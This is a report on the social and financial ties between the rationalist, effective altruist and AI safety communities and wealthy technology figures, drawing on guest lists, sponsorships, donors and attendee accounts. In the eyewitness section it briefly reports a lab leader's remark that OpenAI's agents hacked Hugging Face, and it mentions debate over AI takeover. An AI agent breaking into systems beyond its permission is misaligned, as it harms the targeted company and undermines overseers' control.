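# Social and financial overlap between the AI safety and rationalist communities and the wealthy technology elite

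## The communities, their donors and the three claims about them

The rationalist community, effective altruism and the AI safety community are overlapping movements centred on the San Francisco Bay Area. Many of their members believe that advanced artificial intelligence could do severe harm, including causing human extinction. Many also live and work among the people who build it. They go to conferences with technology founders and investors, accept grants funded by technology fortunes, and take jobs at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

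The technology elite consists of founders, major investors and senior executives of technology companies, and people who have influence through their access to them. For years, mostly insiders asked whether closeness to this elite shapes what the movements' members say about AI. In the autumn of 2026, the question became part of a national political argument in the United States.

### Who the groups are

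The rationalist community grew from two blogs of the late 2000s, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members try to reason well by studying common errors in human thinking, putting probabilities on their beliefs and revising them as evidence comes in. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* entry puts LessWrong at the centre of the movement and names the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander as its main influences. Yudkowsky was concerned about danger from AI from the start. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he began teaching rationality because he thought people needed it before they could do useful research on AI safety.

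Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers by comparing causes and asking where an extra dollar or working year would help most. A large part of the movement now works on risks from AI, but it also funds global health and animal welfare. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, while global health and development has received much more money for many years.

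The AI safety community is broader than the rationalist and effective altruist communities. It includes the researchers, advocates, charities and funders who work to prevent severe harm from AI. Many came through LessWrong or an EA student group, while others are university computer scientists or campaigners with no attachment to either movement. Belonging to one group also does not imply belonging to another, since a rationalist may give nothing to charity and an effective altruist may spend a whole career on malaria.

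These labels have become less reliable with time. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an undated essay on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Its example, which it says is fictionalised, is a retreat of about 25 people, run by a former EA group under a new, neutral name, where three or four guests were vegetarian. Before 2023 the writer would have expected about 70%. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Barnes (2023) wrote that the two began to separate around 2022, though he called his account rough speculation. By the time *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* appeared, some people regarded EA as a legacy movement that was fading. Counting effective altruists at a frontier lab by asking who accepts the name will therefore miss people whom the movement trained, funded or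 introduced to their employers.

*EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) defines the community by shared ideas rather than membership. It groups philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety, AI governance and parts of the frontier AI industry into a single "EA formation", which includes anyone whose outlook was shaped by a recognisable set of ideas. This grouping suits a history of ideas but works poorly for measuring overlap, because a group that already contains parts of the AI industry overlaps with that industry by definition.

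### The donors

Four wealthy men appear repeatedly in this history. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early Facebook investor, was the first prominent technology financier to support Yudkowsky's circle. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has supported rationalist and AI safety organisations for many years. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, runs the foundation Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures supplies most of the money for Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the largest funder of AI safety work. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a major EA donor and the movement's best-known figure until FTX collapsed in 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

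### From the blogs to the disputes of 2026

The worry about AI predates the blogs. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines and the future of humanity, to February 2000. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), followed that July. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, with Yudkowsky as the other main contributor and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on an early list of writers.

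Also in 2006, Thiel, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI that ran until 2012. The founders had been concerned about AI for about six years before Thiel became a patron, but people who discovered the subject through LessWrong, which opened in February 2009, joined a community that already had a wealthy patron.

Effective altruism began separately, in England. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and its members pledged at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011. The two movements soon shared readers, and then houses and offices in the Bay Area. Around 2013 many of LessWrong's core writers stopped posting there, partly because the physical community in the Bay Area had grown so much, according to LessWrong. This makes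 the movement's friendships harder to study, because there is less public record from the period when private ties were multiplying.

In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, which presented itself as the more safety-minded company. The team behind LessWrong became Lightcone Infrastructure the same year, according to the EA Forum, and went on to run Lighthaven, a conference campus in a former Berkeley hotel. FTX failed in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so EA lost its most visible donor just as AI safety, its most unusual cause, was attracting wide public attention. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of professors and the heads of leading AI companies signed. Two years later Metz (2025) reported in the New York Times article *The Rise of Silicon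 Valley’s Techno-Religion* that rationalists and technology figures regularly gathered at Lighthaven.

The disputes of autumn 2026 began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Within days, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic issued their own warnings.

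Trump administration officials responded by attacking effective altruism. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) collected examples from the Pentagon, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology dangerous. They read the campaign as an attempt to discredit a much broader public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. In a Politico poll they cite, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

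In November the criticism came from the opposite side. On the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using its safety reputation to court investors and staff. They include Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and leaders of the campaign group PauseAI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that accelerationists who want AI built as fast as possible signed too. So did Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the rationalist and EA worldview. The list had passed 1,000 names by November 24, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). On the day of the share sale, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) accused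 the movement of having grown too close to the companies.

### Three claims that critics run together

Most accusations about these ties combine claims about composition, structure and influence. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

The composition claim is that the same kinds of people attend rationalist events and elite technology gatherings. Guest lists with many names in common would support it, as would surveys showing that the two groups have similar jobs and incomes. The comparison needs a baseline. If one guest in ten at a Lighthaven conference works at a frontier lab, that figure means little without a count of lab employees at an ordinary software conference in San Francisco. People tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily, so programmers in Berkeley will know other programmers whatever their views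 on extinction risk. The claim would fail if the overlap were no greater than at other local technology events, or if it were confined to a few famous speakers while most attendees were students and junior researchers. Speakers are a poor guide to who attends, because organisers seek them out. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Should rationality be a movement* remarked that the old Singularity Summit and EA Global, the main EA conference series, had much the same attitude to high-status speakers.

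The structure claim is that both social worlds run on invitation, with hosts who choose the guests, patrons who pay, and conversations that stay private. Evidence for it would be admission rules, records of who paid, bans on quoting what people say, and accounts of jobs or grants that began in a conversation at an event. Open ticket sales, published talks and decisions debated in public would count against it. LessWrong is a partial counterexample, since anyone can read it. The similarity also proves less than it seems to, because academic workshops have hosts, sponsors and closed guest lists too, and a gathering of graduate students with no money can be as exclusive as a billionaire's dinner. The similarity would be interesting if the guests at these closed events also controlled money or companies.

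The influence claim is that money and friendship change what members say in public. It is the most serious claim and the hardest to test, partly because rival critics predict opposite effects. eNCA reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has argued that groups tied to EA form an industry pushing for tougher AI regulation. On this view, the donors' money pays for alarm. Williams fears that ties to the companies will leave the movement unable to stop them. The Associated Press mentions other sceptics who think the companies' own warnings are meant to make their products seem all-powerful. Unless critics say in advance which effect they expect, they can treat any statement as evidence of influence, attributing frightening ones to the donors and mild ones to the companies.

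The claim can be tested once its direction is specified. If the claim is that ties to a lab make people go easy on it, strong evidence would be a person who criticised the lab, received money or a job from someone with a stake in it, and then became less critical without any new evidence about the lab's conduct. A gap between people's private and public opinions would also support the claim, as would people who criticise every lab harshly except the one where their friends work. Open criticism of a patron by someone with something to lose would count against it, as would equally mild views among people with no ties to the lab.

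The MisAnthropic Statement refutes the crudest version of the claim, that nobody from the safety world dares to attack Anthropic. It cannot settle a narrower version, that employees, grantees and people who hope to be either keep quiet, because a list of signatures does not show who stayed silent.

The influence of friendship is even harder to document than that of money, so a first-hand admission is useful. Rao, who has been friends with many rationalists for nearly twenty years and disagrees with their basic ideas, writes that when one of his opinions could hurt a friendship, he generally erred on the side of "not being too public" with it. This is one man's habit, and he held back criticism of the movement's ideas, not of a company's conduct. But the influence claim requires the same mechanism, in which people hold back criticism to protect a friendship, and he did so without being paid.

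### Selection and funder influence

Either selection or funder influence could explain even a perfect match between a donor's opinions and those of the people the donor funds. Selection means that funders back people who already agree with them, so no one has changed their mind. Funder influence means that people change, soften or withhold a view because of who pays them or might pay them.

In an invented example, Mara Holt owns part of a ferry company and thinks its boats are safe. She gives money to Safe Crossings, a charity that reports on ferry accidents, and it publishes a favourable report on her company. Perhaps the charity had praised the company for years, and Holt gave because she liked what she read. Or perhaps it used to be critical, and its director softened the report to keep the grant. A reader who sees only the grant and the report cannot tell which happened.

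More cases of the same kind do not help. Let there be ten such charities, of which Holt funds five:

| | Views before the grants | Who gets the money | Views afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 5 favourable, 5 critical | The 5 favourable charities | All 5 funded charities favourable, all 5 others critical |
| Funder influence | 10 critical | Any 5, by lottery | All 5 funded charities favourable, all 5 others critical |

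The last column is the same in both rows. Funding and opinion are perfectly correlated in each, and they would still be with a thousand charities instead of ten.

The rows differ in the column of earlier views, so dates matter a great deal in this dispute. A charity that held its opinion long before it met the donor did not get the opinion from the grant. Even so, a director who hopes for Holt's money may soften a report years before any cheque arrives. Another useful test is whether a charity's views change when its funding stops for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions. The failure of FTX cut off funding in this way, but it also damaged EA's reputation, and a charity might have changed its tone for that reason alone.

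Coxon's resignation shows how easily the two explanations get mixed up. Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who rejects the case for extinction risk, treats the episode as part of an organised campaign in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He points to a scholarship that Coxon reportedly received from Good Ventures in 2022, before working at a frontier lab. He concedes that the exact amount is online gossip, and nothing he cites shows that anyone directed the resignation. He also says that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt and that Coxon was an effective altruist before he was a hands-on AI researcher. If that is right, the foundation seems to have selected a young man who already shared its concerns. The grant is weak evidence for the further claim that allies coordinated.

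Defenders of the movements usually reply that the movements' concerns are sincere, older than the money and shared by outsiders. Sincerity is a weak defence, because people whose views have drifted towards a patron's may sincerely hold them. The age of the concerns is a better argument, at least for those who were writing about AI in 2000, and agreement from people with no ties is better still. None of these arguments rebuts the claims about composition and structure, which could be true even of an entirely honest movement.

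Selection also changes public debate. Holt's five favourable charities can now hire researchers and press officers, while the five critical ones cannot. Newspaper readers will mostly hear that the ferries are safe, even though nobody at any of the ten charities has changed their mind.

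## Guest lists: who is named at the events

Conference organisers publish their guests' names, so anyone can check the claim about who attends. Four events at Lighthaven have guest lists long enough to use. Rationalists or their associates run two of them and outside organisations run the other two, and the two groups of events attract rather different people.

### Who runs which event

The team behind LessWrong runs LessOnline, a festival for bloggers and their readers. LessOnline's *A Festival of Writers Who are Wrong on the Internet* announced it as "a rationalist conference". Manifest, usually held a week later, is a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability. Manifold, a company that runs a prediction market site, hosts it with Manifund, a related charity. Manifest draws many rationalists, along with gamblers, economists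 and political forecasters.

The other two events hire the campus. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank, runs The Curve, an invitation-only conference on where AI is heading. The Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological and economic progress, runs the Progress Conference. According to the institute's *Progress Conference 2025*, the keynote speakers that year included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Michael Kratsios of the White House science office. Altman's visit is not evidence about who goes to rationalist events, because the Roots of Progress Institute hosted the conference and the rationalists only rented out the campus.

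Manifest and The Curve are not completely separate. In *The Curve 2025* (2025), the Golden Gate Institute for AI named Manifund as its co-host for that year, so one charity helped put on both events within four months.

### Sorting the names by job

The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists 50 people who took part in The Curve in 2024 or 2025, with their employers. For its 2025 festival, Manifest advertised 16 "notable guests" with job titles and another 35 people it thought likely to come, without titles. About half of those 35 appear with a job or description on another event page, such as Manifest's *Special Guests* from 2023 or its *Schedule* for 2025. A dozen more have well-known public careers. The remaining seven are hard to identify with confidence and are uncoded in the table.

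Each person gets one category, according to their employer at the time. Google and Google DeepMind both count as frontier labs. Former officials are classified by their present job. Civil society includes founders of charities and the staff of think tanks, foundations, nonprofit research institutes and unions. "Writer" includes journalists and other media figures.

| | The Curve, 2024 and 2025 (50 names) | Manifest 2025, notable guests (16) | Manifest 2025, all names (51) |
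|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 9 (18%) | 1 (6%) | 4 (8%) |
| Founder or investor | 8 (16%) | 5 (31%) | 11 (22%) |
| Government | 2 (4%) | 0 | 0 |
| Civil society or labour | 17 (34%) | 2 (13%) | 9 (18%) |
| Academic | 5 (10%) | 1 (6%) | 2 (4%) |
| Writer | 6 (12%) | 6 (38%) | 15 (29%) |
| Other | 3 (6%) | 1 (6%) | 3 (6%) |
| Uncoded | 0 | 0 | 7 (14%) |

Writers are the largest group at Manifest, and civil society is the largest at The Curve, where it includes Randi Weingarten, the president of a teachers' union, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology. Around a third of the advertised guests at each event are frontier-lab staff, founders or investors (17 of 50 at The Curve and 15 of 51 at Manifest). The Curve has more lab staff and fewer founders than Manifest.

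Some codes are judgement calls. Aparna Chennapragada, Microsoft's chief product officer, is coded as "Other" because the usual examples of frontier labs do not include Microsoft. Counting her as a lab guest would raise the labs' share at The Curve from 18% to 20%, and leaving out Greg Corrado of Google would lower it to 16%. Manifest's share is much less certain. If all seven uncoded guests worked at labs, it would rise from 8% to 22%, above The Curve's. Even if both lists were random samples and every code were correct, a gap of 18% against 8% between lists this short would occur by chance about one time in seven.

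The guest lists are not random samples. The Golden Gate Institute for AI describes participants at *The Curve* as "curated to mix views, expertise, and spheres of influence", and the organisers want accelerationists and labour leaders among them. The 34% from civil society therefore partly reflects whom the organisers chose to invite. An organiser who wants the event to look balanced also has a reason to advertise the union president ahead of a tenth lab researcher. Manifest's organisers advertised bloggers because they wanted names that would sell tickets to blog readers.

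LessOnline's 2024 list has the same problem in an extreme form. LessOnline is a festival for writers, and all 24 names appear under the heading of writers attending, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and the philosopher Agnes Callard. Coding the names would therefore show only that the festival advertises writers.

### How many names the events share

Three people appear on both The Curve's list and Manifest's: Divya Siddarth, who runs the Collective Intelligence Project; Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis; and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Together the lists name 98 different people (50 + 51 − 3), so about 3% are on both.

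That looks like strong evidence that the events have separate crowds, but it is much weaker than it looks. Suppose that Manifest had 600 guests and The Curve had 350, and that 100 people went to both. Suppose also that each organiser chose which names to publish by lottery. Someone who attended both events would have a 50 in 350 chance of appearing on The Curve's list and a 51 in 600 chance of appearing on Manifest's. The expected number of shared names is then

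100 × (50/350) × (51/600) ≈ 1.2

If the published names were a random sample of guests, the two lists would share about one name even if more than a quarter of The Curve's guests had also gone to Manifest. Three shared names would imply that about 247 people, or 70% of The Curve's guests, went to both. That estimate is unreliable because organisers publish the names of prominent people, who receive more invitations than most. Unless we know how many more, we cannot estimate the number of shared guests from the shared names.

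The counts are more useful for comparing one pair of events with another:

| Pair of lists | Shared names | Different people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessOnline 2024 and Manifest 2025 | 7 | 68 | 10% |
| Manifest 2025 and Progress Conference 2025 | 5 | 108 | 5% |
| Manifest 2025 and The Curve 2024–25 | 3 | 98 | 3% |
| The Curve 2024–25 and Progress Conference 2025 | 2 | 110 | 2% |
| LessOnline 2024 and The Curve 2024–25 | 0 | 74 | 0% |
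| LessOnline 2024 and Progress Conference 2025 | 0 | 86 | 0% |

The two rationalist-run events, LessOnline and Manifest, share the most names. LessOnline shares none with either of the events that hire the campus, but Manifest shares five with the Progress Conference, including Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, and Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch. Hammond is the only person on three of the four lists. He is a think-tank economist who writes about AI policy, and is neither a billionaire nor a prominent rationalist.

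These comparisons rest on small numbers, and the LessOnline list is a year older than most of the others. The comparisons also test only whether there is one social circle, which is narrower than the composition claim. Two events could attract the same kinds of people without having a single guest in common, so the table of jobs is a better test of that claim.

### The 2026 lists

By autumn 2026, The Curve had named 88 speakers, nine of whom had also been among the earlier 50. Four of the 88 had been on Manifest's 2025 list (Alexander, Brown, Hammond and the journalist Kevin Roose). That is 4 of 135 different people, or 3% again.

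Ten of the 88 people on the 2026 list worked for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and two more for the OpenAI Foundation. The labs' share was therefore 11%, or 14% with the Foundation included, somewhat lower than before. But the lab people were more senior. Jack Clark was the only co-founder of OpenAI or Anthropic among the earlier 50. In 2026 there were four: Clark and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation, and John Schulman, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines. Government's share doubled, from 4% to 8%. The seven officials included two members of the US House of Representatives, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and Alex Bores of the New York State Assembly. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, was also on the list. These founders, legislators and Berger were all due to attend the same weekend conference,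 which is the best evidence in any of these lists for the composition claim, and rationalists did not organise the event.

Classifying guests by employer also has a weakness. A count of lab staff places each person either inside or outside the labs, but comparing the two years shows that some guests moved between the two in about a year. Divyansh Kaushik is listed first at a consultancy, Beacon Global Strategies, and then at OpenAI. Joshua Achiam's listing changed from OpenAI to "Independent". Santi Ruiz appeared at the 2025 Progress Conference under the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026* lists his employer as Anthropic.

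That page's first announcement names 27 speakers. Two of them work at frontier labs, and one, the writer Patrick McKenzie, was on Manifest's 2025 list. A fuller list would probably show more overlap. The 2026 announcements for the two rationalist-run events are less helpful. LessOnline gave dates and prices but no guests when it opened ticket sales, and Manifest promised "500-650 exceptional people" with a speaker list to follow.

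### What the published names leave out

Manifest's advertising listed each notable guest with a prediction market's odds that the person would attend. Fourteen of the 16 are at 100%. The other two, Michael Lewis, who wrote *Moneyball*, and Luana Lopes Lara, a co-founder of the betting exchange Kalshi, are at 0%. Odds that extreme usually mean that the bets have been settled, in which case neither of them came. Removing both from the comparison with The Curve still leaves three shared names among 96 people. Their possible absence matters more for claims that a particular celebrity attended, because the guests were advertised before the event.

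Other organisers do not publish such odds. The Golden Gate Institute for AI advertised Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as a speaker for the 2026 conference, but he is not among the 88 people named on the conference's own page. He may have withdrawn, or one of the pages may have been out of date.

Most guests never appear on any list. The Curve had 220 participants in 2024, and *What I Saw Around The Curve*, by Eli Pariser, an author who attended in 2025, puts that year's attendance at about 350. The institute has published 50 names for those roughly 570 places, or about 9%. LessOnline (2025) reported that it invited over 100 writers to its first festival for free, that most of them came, and that it also sold over 300 tickets. Its 24 advertised names are about 6% of that crowd. The Progress Conference names a larger share of its attendees, with 62 speakers listed for a little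 over 350 people.

Attendees who are not named are unlikely to resemble the advertised guests. A graduate student who paid for a LessOnline ticket out of a stipend would have no reason to be advertised, and neither would a junior engineer at Anthropic. The lists therefore probably overstate how famous the attendees are at every event, but they could overstate or understate the share who work at AI labs. Registration records that included employers would show that share. The surveys of ordinary members are the nearest public substitute.

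Founders and lab staff speak at nearly every AI event in San Francisco. The AI Conference, a general industry event with no connection to rationalism, lists a product director from Google DeepMind and co-founders of two startups among its 2026 speakers. The investment firm Sequoia Capital gathered more than 150 founders and researchers at a more exclusive event in April 2026. According to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), they included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Boris Cherny of Anthropic. Manifest's 8% from the labs is modest by comparison. The published lists can show that founders and lab staff are a visible minority at these events, but someone would have to code a dozen ordinary Bay Area conferences by the same rules to show that there are unusually many of them.

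### Who pays for the events

Sponsorship is a more direct tie than a shared guest. Manifest's 2025 sponsors were mostly in or close to the betting business. Polymarket, a prediction market, was the headline sponsor, followed by Kalshi and the newsletter company Substack. The five smaller sponsors included Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. No frontier AI lab sponsored the event. Two of the 16 notable guests, Substack chief executive Chris Best and Lopes Lara of Kalshi, came from the sponsors' leadership, though Lopes Lara apparently did not attend. Manifest's count of founders may therefore partly reflect sponsorship, because a founder whose company pays for the event has a business reason to speak there, whatever their view of rationalism.

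The events that rent the campus sell access openly. The Golden Gate Institute for AI offered sponsorships of The Curve for $8,000 to $80,000, and the top package included a prime-time session on the main stage and 12 tickets, four of them VIP. If every limited package sold, they would bring in $280,000, not counting the cheapest tier, which had no limit. The price list does not name sponsors, so an outsider cannot tell which sessions a company bought. Sponsoring the Progress Conference costs between $5,000 and $150,000 and can include tickets to a VIP reception.

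The Roots of Progress Institute has thanked Coefficient Giving and the trading firm Jane Street among its early sponsors for 2026. Coefficient Giving therefore helps pay for the Progress Conference, where founders and investors meet, a connection that the guest lists alone would not show. The conference exists to celebrate technology and speed it up, which suggests that Coefficient Giving's funding does not only promote alarm about AI.

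### The Edge dinners

Critics have compared Lighthaven with the salons of the technology elite. Edge, a foundation that the New York literary agent John Brockman ran for scientists, authors and technology executives, is a well-documented example of such a salon. Its best-known event was an annual "billionaires' dinner" held during the TED conference. The blog post *Ultimate party list?* reproduces the 2010 guest list, which gives the names and jobs of 87 people, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, and Bill Gates of Microsoft. By the rules used above, about 26 of the guests (30%) were founders, owners or investors, compared with 22% at Manifest and 16% at The Curve. One guest worked for the US State Department, and none represented a union.

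By this measure, Manifest is closer to an Edge dinner than The Curve is. But the founders named at Edge dinners had built some of the largest companies in the world, while those named at Manifest had built Substack, Twitch and Manifold. The measure puts Bezos in the same category as the founder of a play-money betting site, so it doesn't reflect wealth or power, and the difference in power is why people find the comparison with Edge interesting.

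Only one person from the 2010 Edge dinner, the publisher Tim O'Reilly, is among the 50 people named for The Curve, and none is on Manifest's list. The events are fifteen years apart, so little overlap is expected. Shared names are also easy to find, and they don't show that one event succeeded another. The roboticist Rodney Brooks attended the Edge dinner in 2010 and is a speaker at The AI Conference in 2026, but that conference is not a successor to Edge.

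The AI safety community has held at least one event of its own with guests as prominent as Edge's. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought researchers and funders to Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Elon Musk and Hassabis sat on a panel about superintelligence there with Nick Bostrom and Jaan Tallinn. The claim that such events bring AI safety figures together with the technology elite was true of this small, invitation-only conference, but it is weaker for the open festivals at Lighthaven.

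Edge also differed from the Lighthaven events in how it raised money. In 2019 BuzzFeed News reviewed Edge's tax filings for 2001 to 2017 and found that the foundation had received almost $857,000 in donations, including $638,000 (74%) from foundations associated with Jeffrey Epstein. Epstein, a financier, was convicted of sex crimes in 2008 and died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. BuzzFeed News concluded that Edge could not have held its full range of events without him.

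Edge earned about $1.48 million from books and spent about $1.27 million on running costs, which left $210,000. Other donors gave about $219,000, bringing the total to $429,000. Edge spent $706,000 on travel, conferences and meetings. Without Epstein, Brockman could have paid for some dinners, but he would have been about $277,000 short of the cost of the programme he ran. The last dinner took place in March 2015, the year of Epstein's last recorded gift.

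Nothing in the published record of the Lighthaven events suggests that one patron paid for most of the access to the guests. Manifest alone had eight sponsors. But the Golden Gate Institute's price list doesn't name sponsors, and an outsider could have trouble spotting a single large donor. Edge's guests couldn't easily see who was paying either. The physicist David Deutsch, who won a $100,000 Edge prize funded by Epstein, told BuzzFeed News that he thought Edge had given him the sponsor's name but that it "meant nothing" to him.

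### A name in a file

Epstein's connection with Edge also shows that a person's absence from an organiser's guest list is poor evidence that they did not attend. According to BuzzFeed News, Epstein attended the 2011 billionaires' dinner, after his conviction. The captions on Edge's published photographs of that evening name Musk, Bezos, Brin and Marissa Mayer, then at Google, but not Epstein. BuzzFeed News also found that Edge had deleted pages showing him at earlier dinners and altered a caption that mentioned him.

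Byline Times (2025) reported that Epstein was on an Edge email list in December 2011 along with leading Silicon Valley founders, and inferred that the founders "were aware of Epstein's ongoing presence". The list doesn't support that inference, because people rarely study the other recipients of a bulk message. The dinner nine months earlier is better evidence, since the guests were at least in one place. But dozens of people attended, and we can't tell from attendance alone who spoke to whom or what anyone knew.

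In *The billionaires' eugenics project*, Heffernan (2026) describes finding her name in the Epstein files that the US Justice Department released. Brockman had been her agent, and he had sent about a dozen mass emails to both her and Epstein. She writes that Brockman kept her at a distance from Edge's events. She also argues that Edge's circle converged on a creed of domination and eugenics, and she treats many of its members as adherents. Her own case is a reason for caution about that argument, because she was a member and appears in the files but evidently held no such creed.

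Documents in the files can also be factually wrong. Vergano (2026), in *Epstein files show a complicated relationship with science and journalism*, describes an email whose sender claimed to have set up a guest editor page for Epstein on *Scientific American*'s blog network, but no such page ever existed.

Contact could still do harm, because Epstein could benefit from people who were not his friends. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, flew on Epstein's plane in 2002 at Brockman's request and told Scientific American that he disliked Epstein at once. Five years later he wrote an opinion on the wording of a law as a favour to Alan Dershowitz, a colleague who also knew Epstein, and Dershowitz used it in Epstein's defence. Pinker has said he did not know what it was for.

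The same caution applies to a claim about the rationalists, that an Epstein foundation gave money in 2009 to the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. The foundation's tax return for that year and the institute's accounts could confirm the gift. The foundation's publicity would not be enough, because BuzzFeed News found that Epstein's foundations had advertised support for many projects that nobody could corroborate.

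If the records confirm the gift, Epstein's money came in 2009, too late to explain the founders' concern about AI. But that was also the year after his conviction, when he resumed his donations to Edge and was trying to repair his reputation, so it would be fair to ask what the institute knew about him. Only letters and emails from the time, not a tax return, could show what it knew or whether anyone there had met him.

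## Eyewitness accounts: how the events work and what people get from them

Published names reveal little about how guests get in, what they may repeat afterwards and what they gain from attending, so the evidence for the structure claim has to come from people who attended or tried to. Few of them are neutral, because organisers want guests to come back and people who buy a festival ticket mostly like that kind of festival.

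### Getting in

Anyone who could pay could attend the Singularity Summit. In *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes, Myers (2009) counted more than 800 people at that year's summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. At Lighthaven, admission depends on the host. LessOnline and Manifest sell tickets, The Curve invites its guests, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that meets there each summer, takes applications.

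A ticket did not necessarily include admission to the private events. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* describes the reception that opened the 2010 summit, in a San Francisco apartment that Peter Thiel had lent for the evening. Scientists and futurists talked beside an open bar while the host, Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute, pointed out the keynote speakers. The paying audience appears only later in the article, in a hotel conference hall. Academic conferences also hold private parties for speakers, but rarely in the apartment of a billionaire start-up investor.

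Manifest sells tickets, but its organisers kept a short list of people they would refuse because of past misconduct in the rationalist and EA communities, according to *Why so many racists at Manifest* (Austin Chen, 2024). They also put security guards at the front entrance.

Metz did not get in. He described Lighthaven as a gated complex that is not always open to outsiders, and reported that Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had declined the New York Times' request for a tour. However, a photograph published with his article, showing Eliezer Yudkowsky in conversation at Manifest 2023, was taken on the campus by a photographer working for the Times. The Curve also invites journalists to the same buildings. Many rationalists already distrusted Metz over an earlier article about Scott Alexander, so the refusal may reflect Lightcone's opinion of him more than a rule about outsiders.

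### What guests may repeat

According to *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), much of The Curve in 2026 ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets guests use what they hear but not reveal who said it. In 2025, some sessions were on the record and others were off the record.

The promise of anonymity seems to make people speak more frankly. One leader of an AI lab said he had become much more worried about the labs losing control after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A friend of Pariser who works at a major lab listened to a rival's plan for keeping its AI safe and found it basically the same as their employer's. The friend said every lab had a plan for the next 14 months, but "nobody has a reasonable plan after that".

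A gap between private and public opinions would support the influence claim, but the rule that encourages these remarks also withholds the lab leader's name, so nobody can check what he has said elsewhere. He may have said the same thing in public. By then, more than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top labs had expressed a similar opinion in an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace the automation of AI research.

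Guests also challenge people from the AI companies directly. In the closing session of the 2025 conference, Jack Clark of Anthropic compared himself to a child who fears that the dark shapes in the bedroom are monsters, turns on the light and finds that they are. The first questioner asked why he was building the monsters if he was so afraid. Clark answered that a company at the frontier could find the dangers and report them openly, which would alert politicians and the public. He conceded that this might expose Anthropic to lawsuits, and raised the idea of legal protection for companies that report on themselves. Pariser found him sincere but thought the plan was like founding Shell to compete with Exxon while being honest about the harm oil does.

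The exchange is evidence against the idea that criticism of Anthropic is taboo at these events. It would be stronger evidence if we knew that the questioner was hoping for a job at Anthropic.

The organisers also gave speaking slots to opponents of the safety movement's ideas. The most crowded session in 2025 was an interview with Joe Allen, a Steve Bannon ally who opposes AI from an apocalyptic Christian point of view. In another session, the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, arguing that intelligence alone would not let a machine take over the world.

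### What people take home

In *LessOnline 2026*, the pseudonymous blogger nomagicpill describes frontier lab staff mingling with hedge fund founders over dinner, and college students talking late into the night with software engineers and teachers. Guests could question people they would not normally have "this much unfettered access" to. In one conversation, the blogger discussed the long hours and strain of working at a frontier lab.

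The blogger also insists that status is all in the observer's mind, and that only misplaced fear keeps people from talking to the festival's minor celebrities. The blogger concedes in parentheses that the celebrities may not have time, but having less time than other people want from you is a large part of status.

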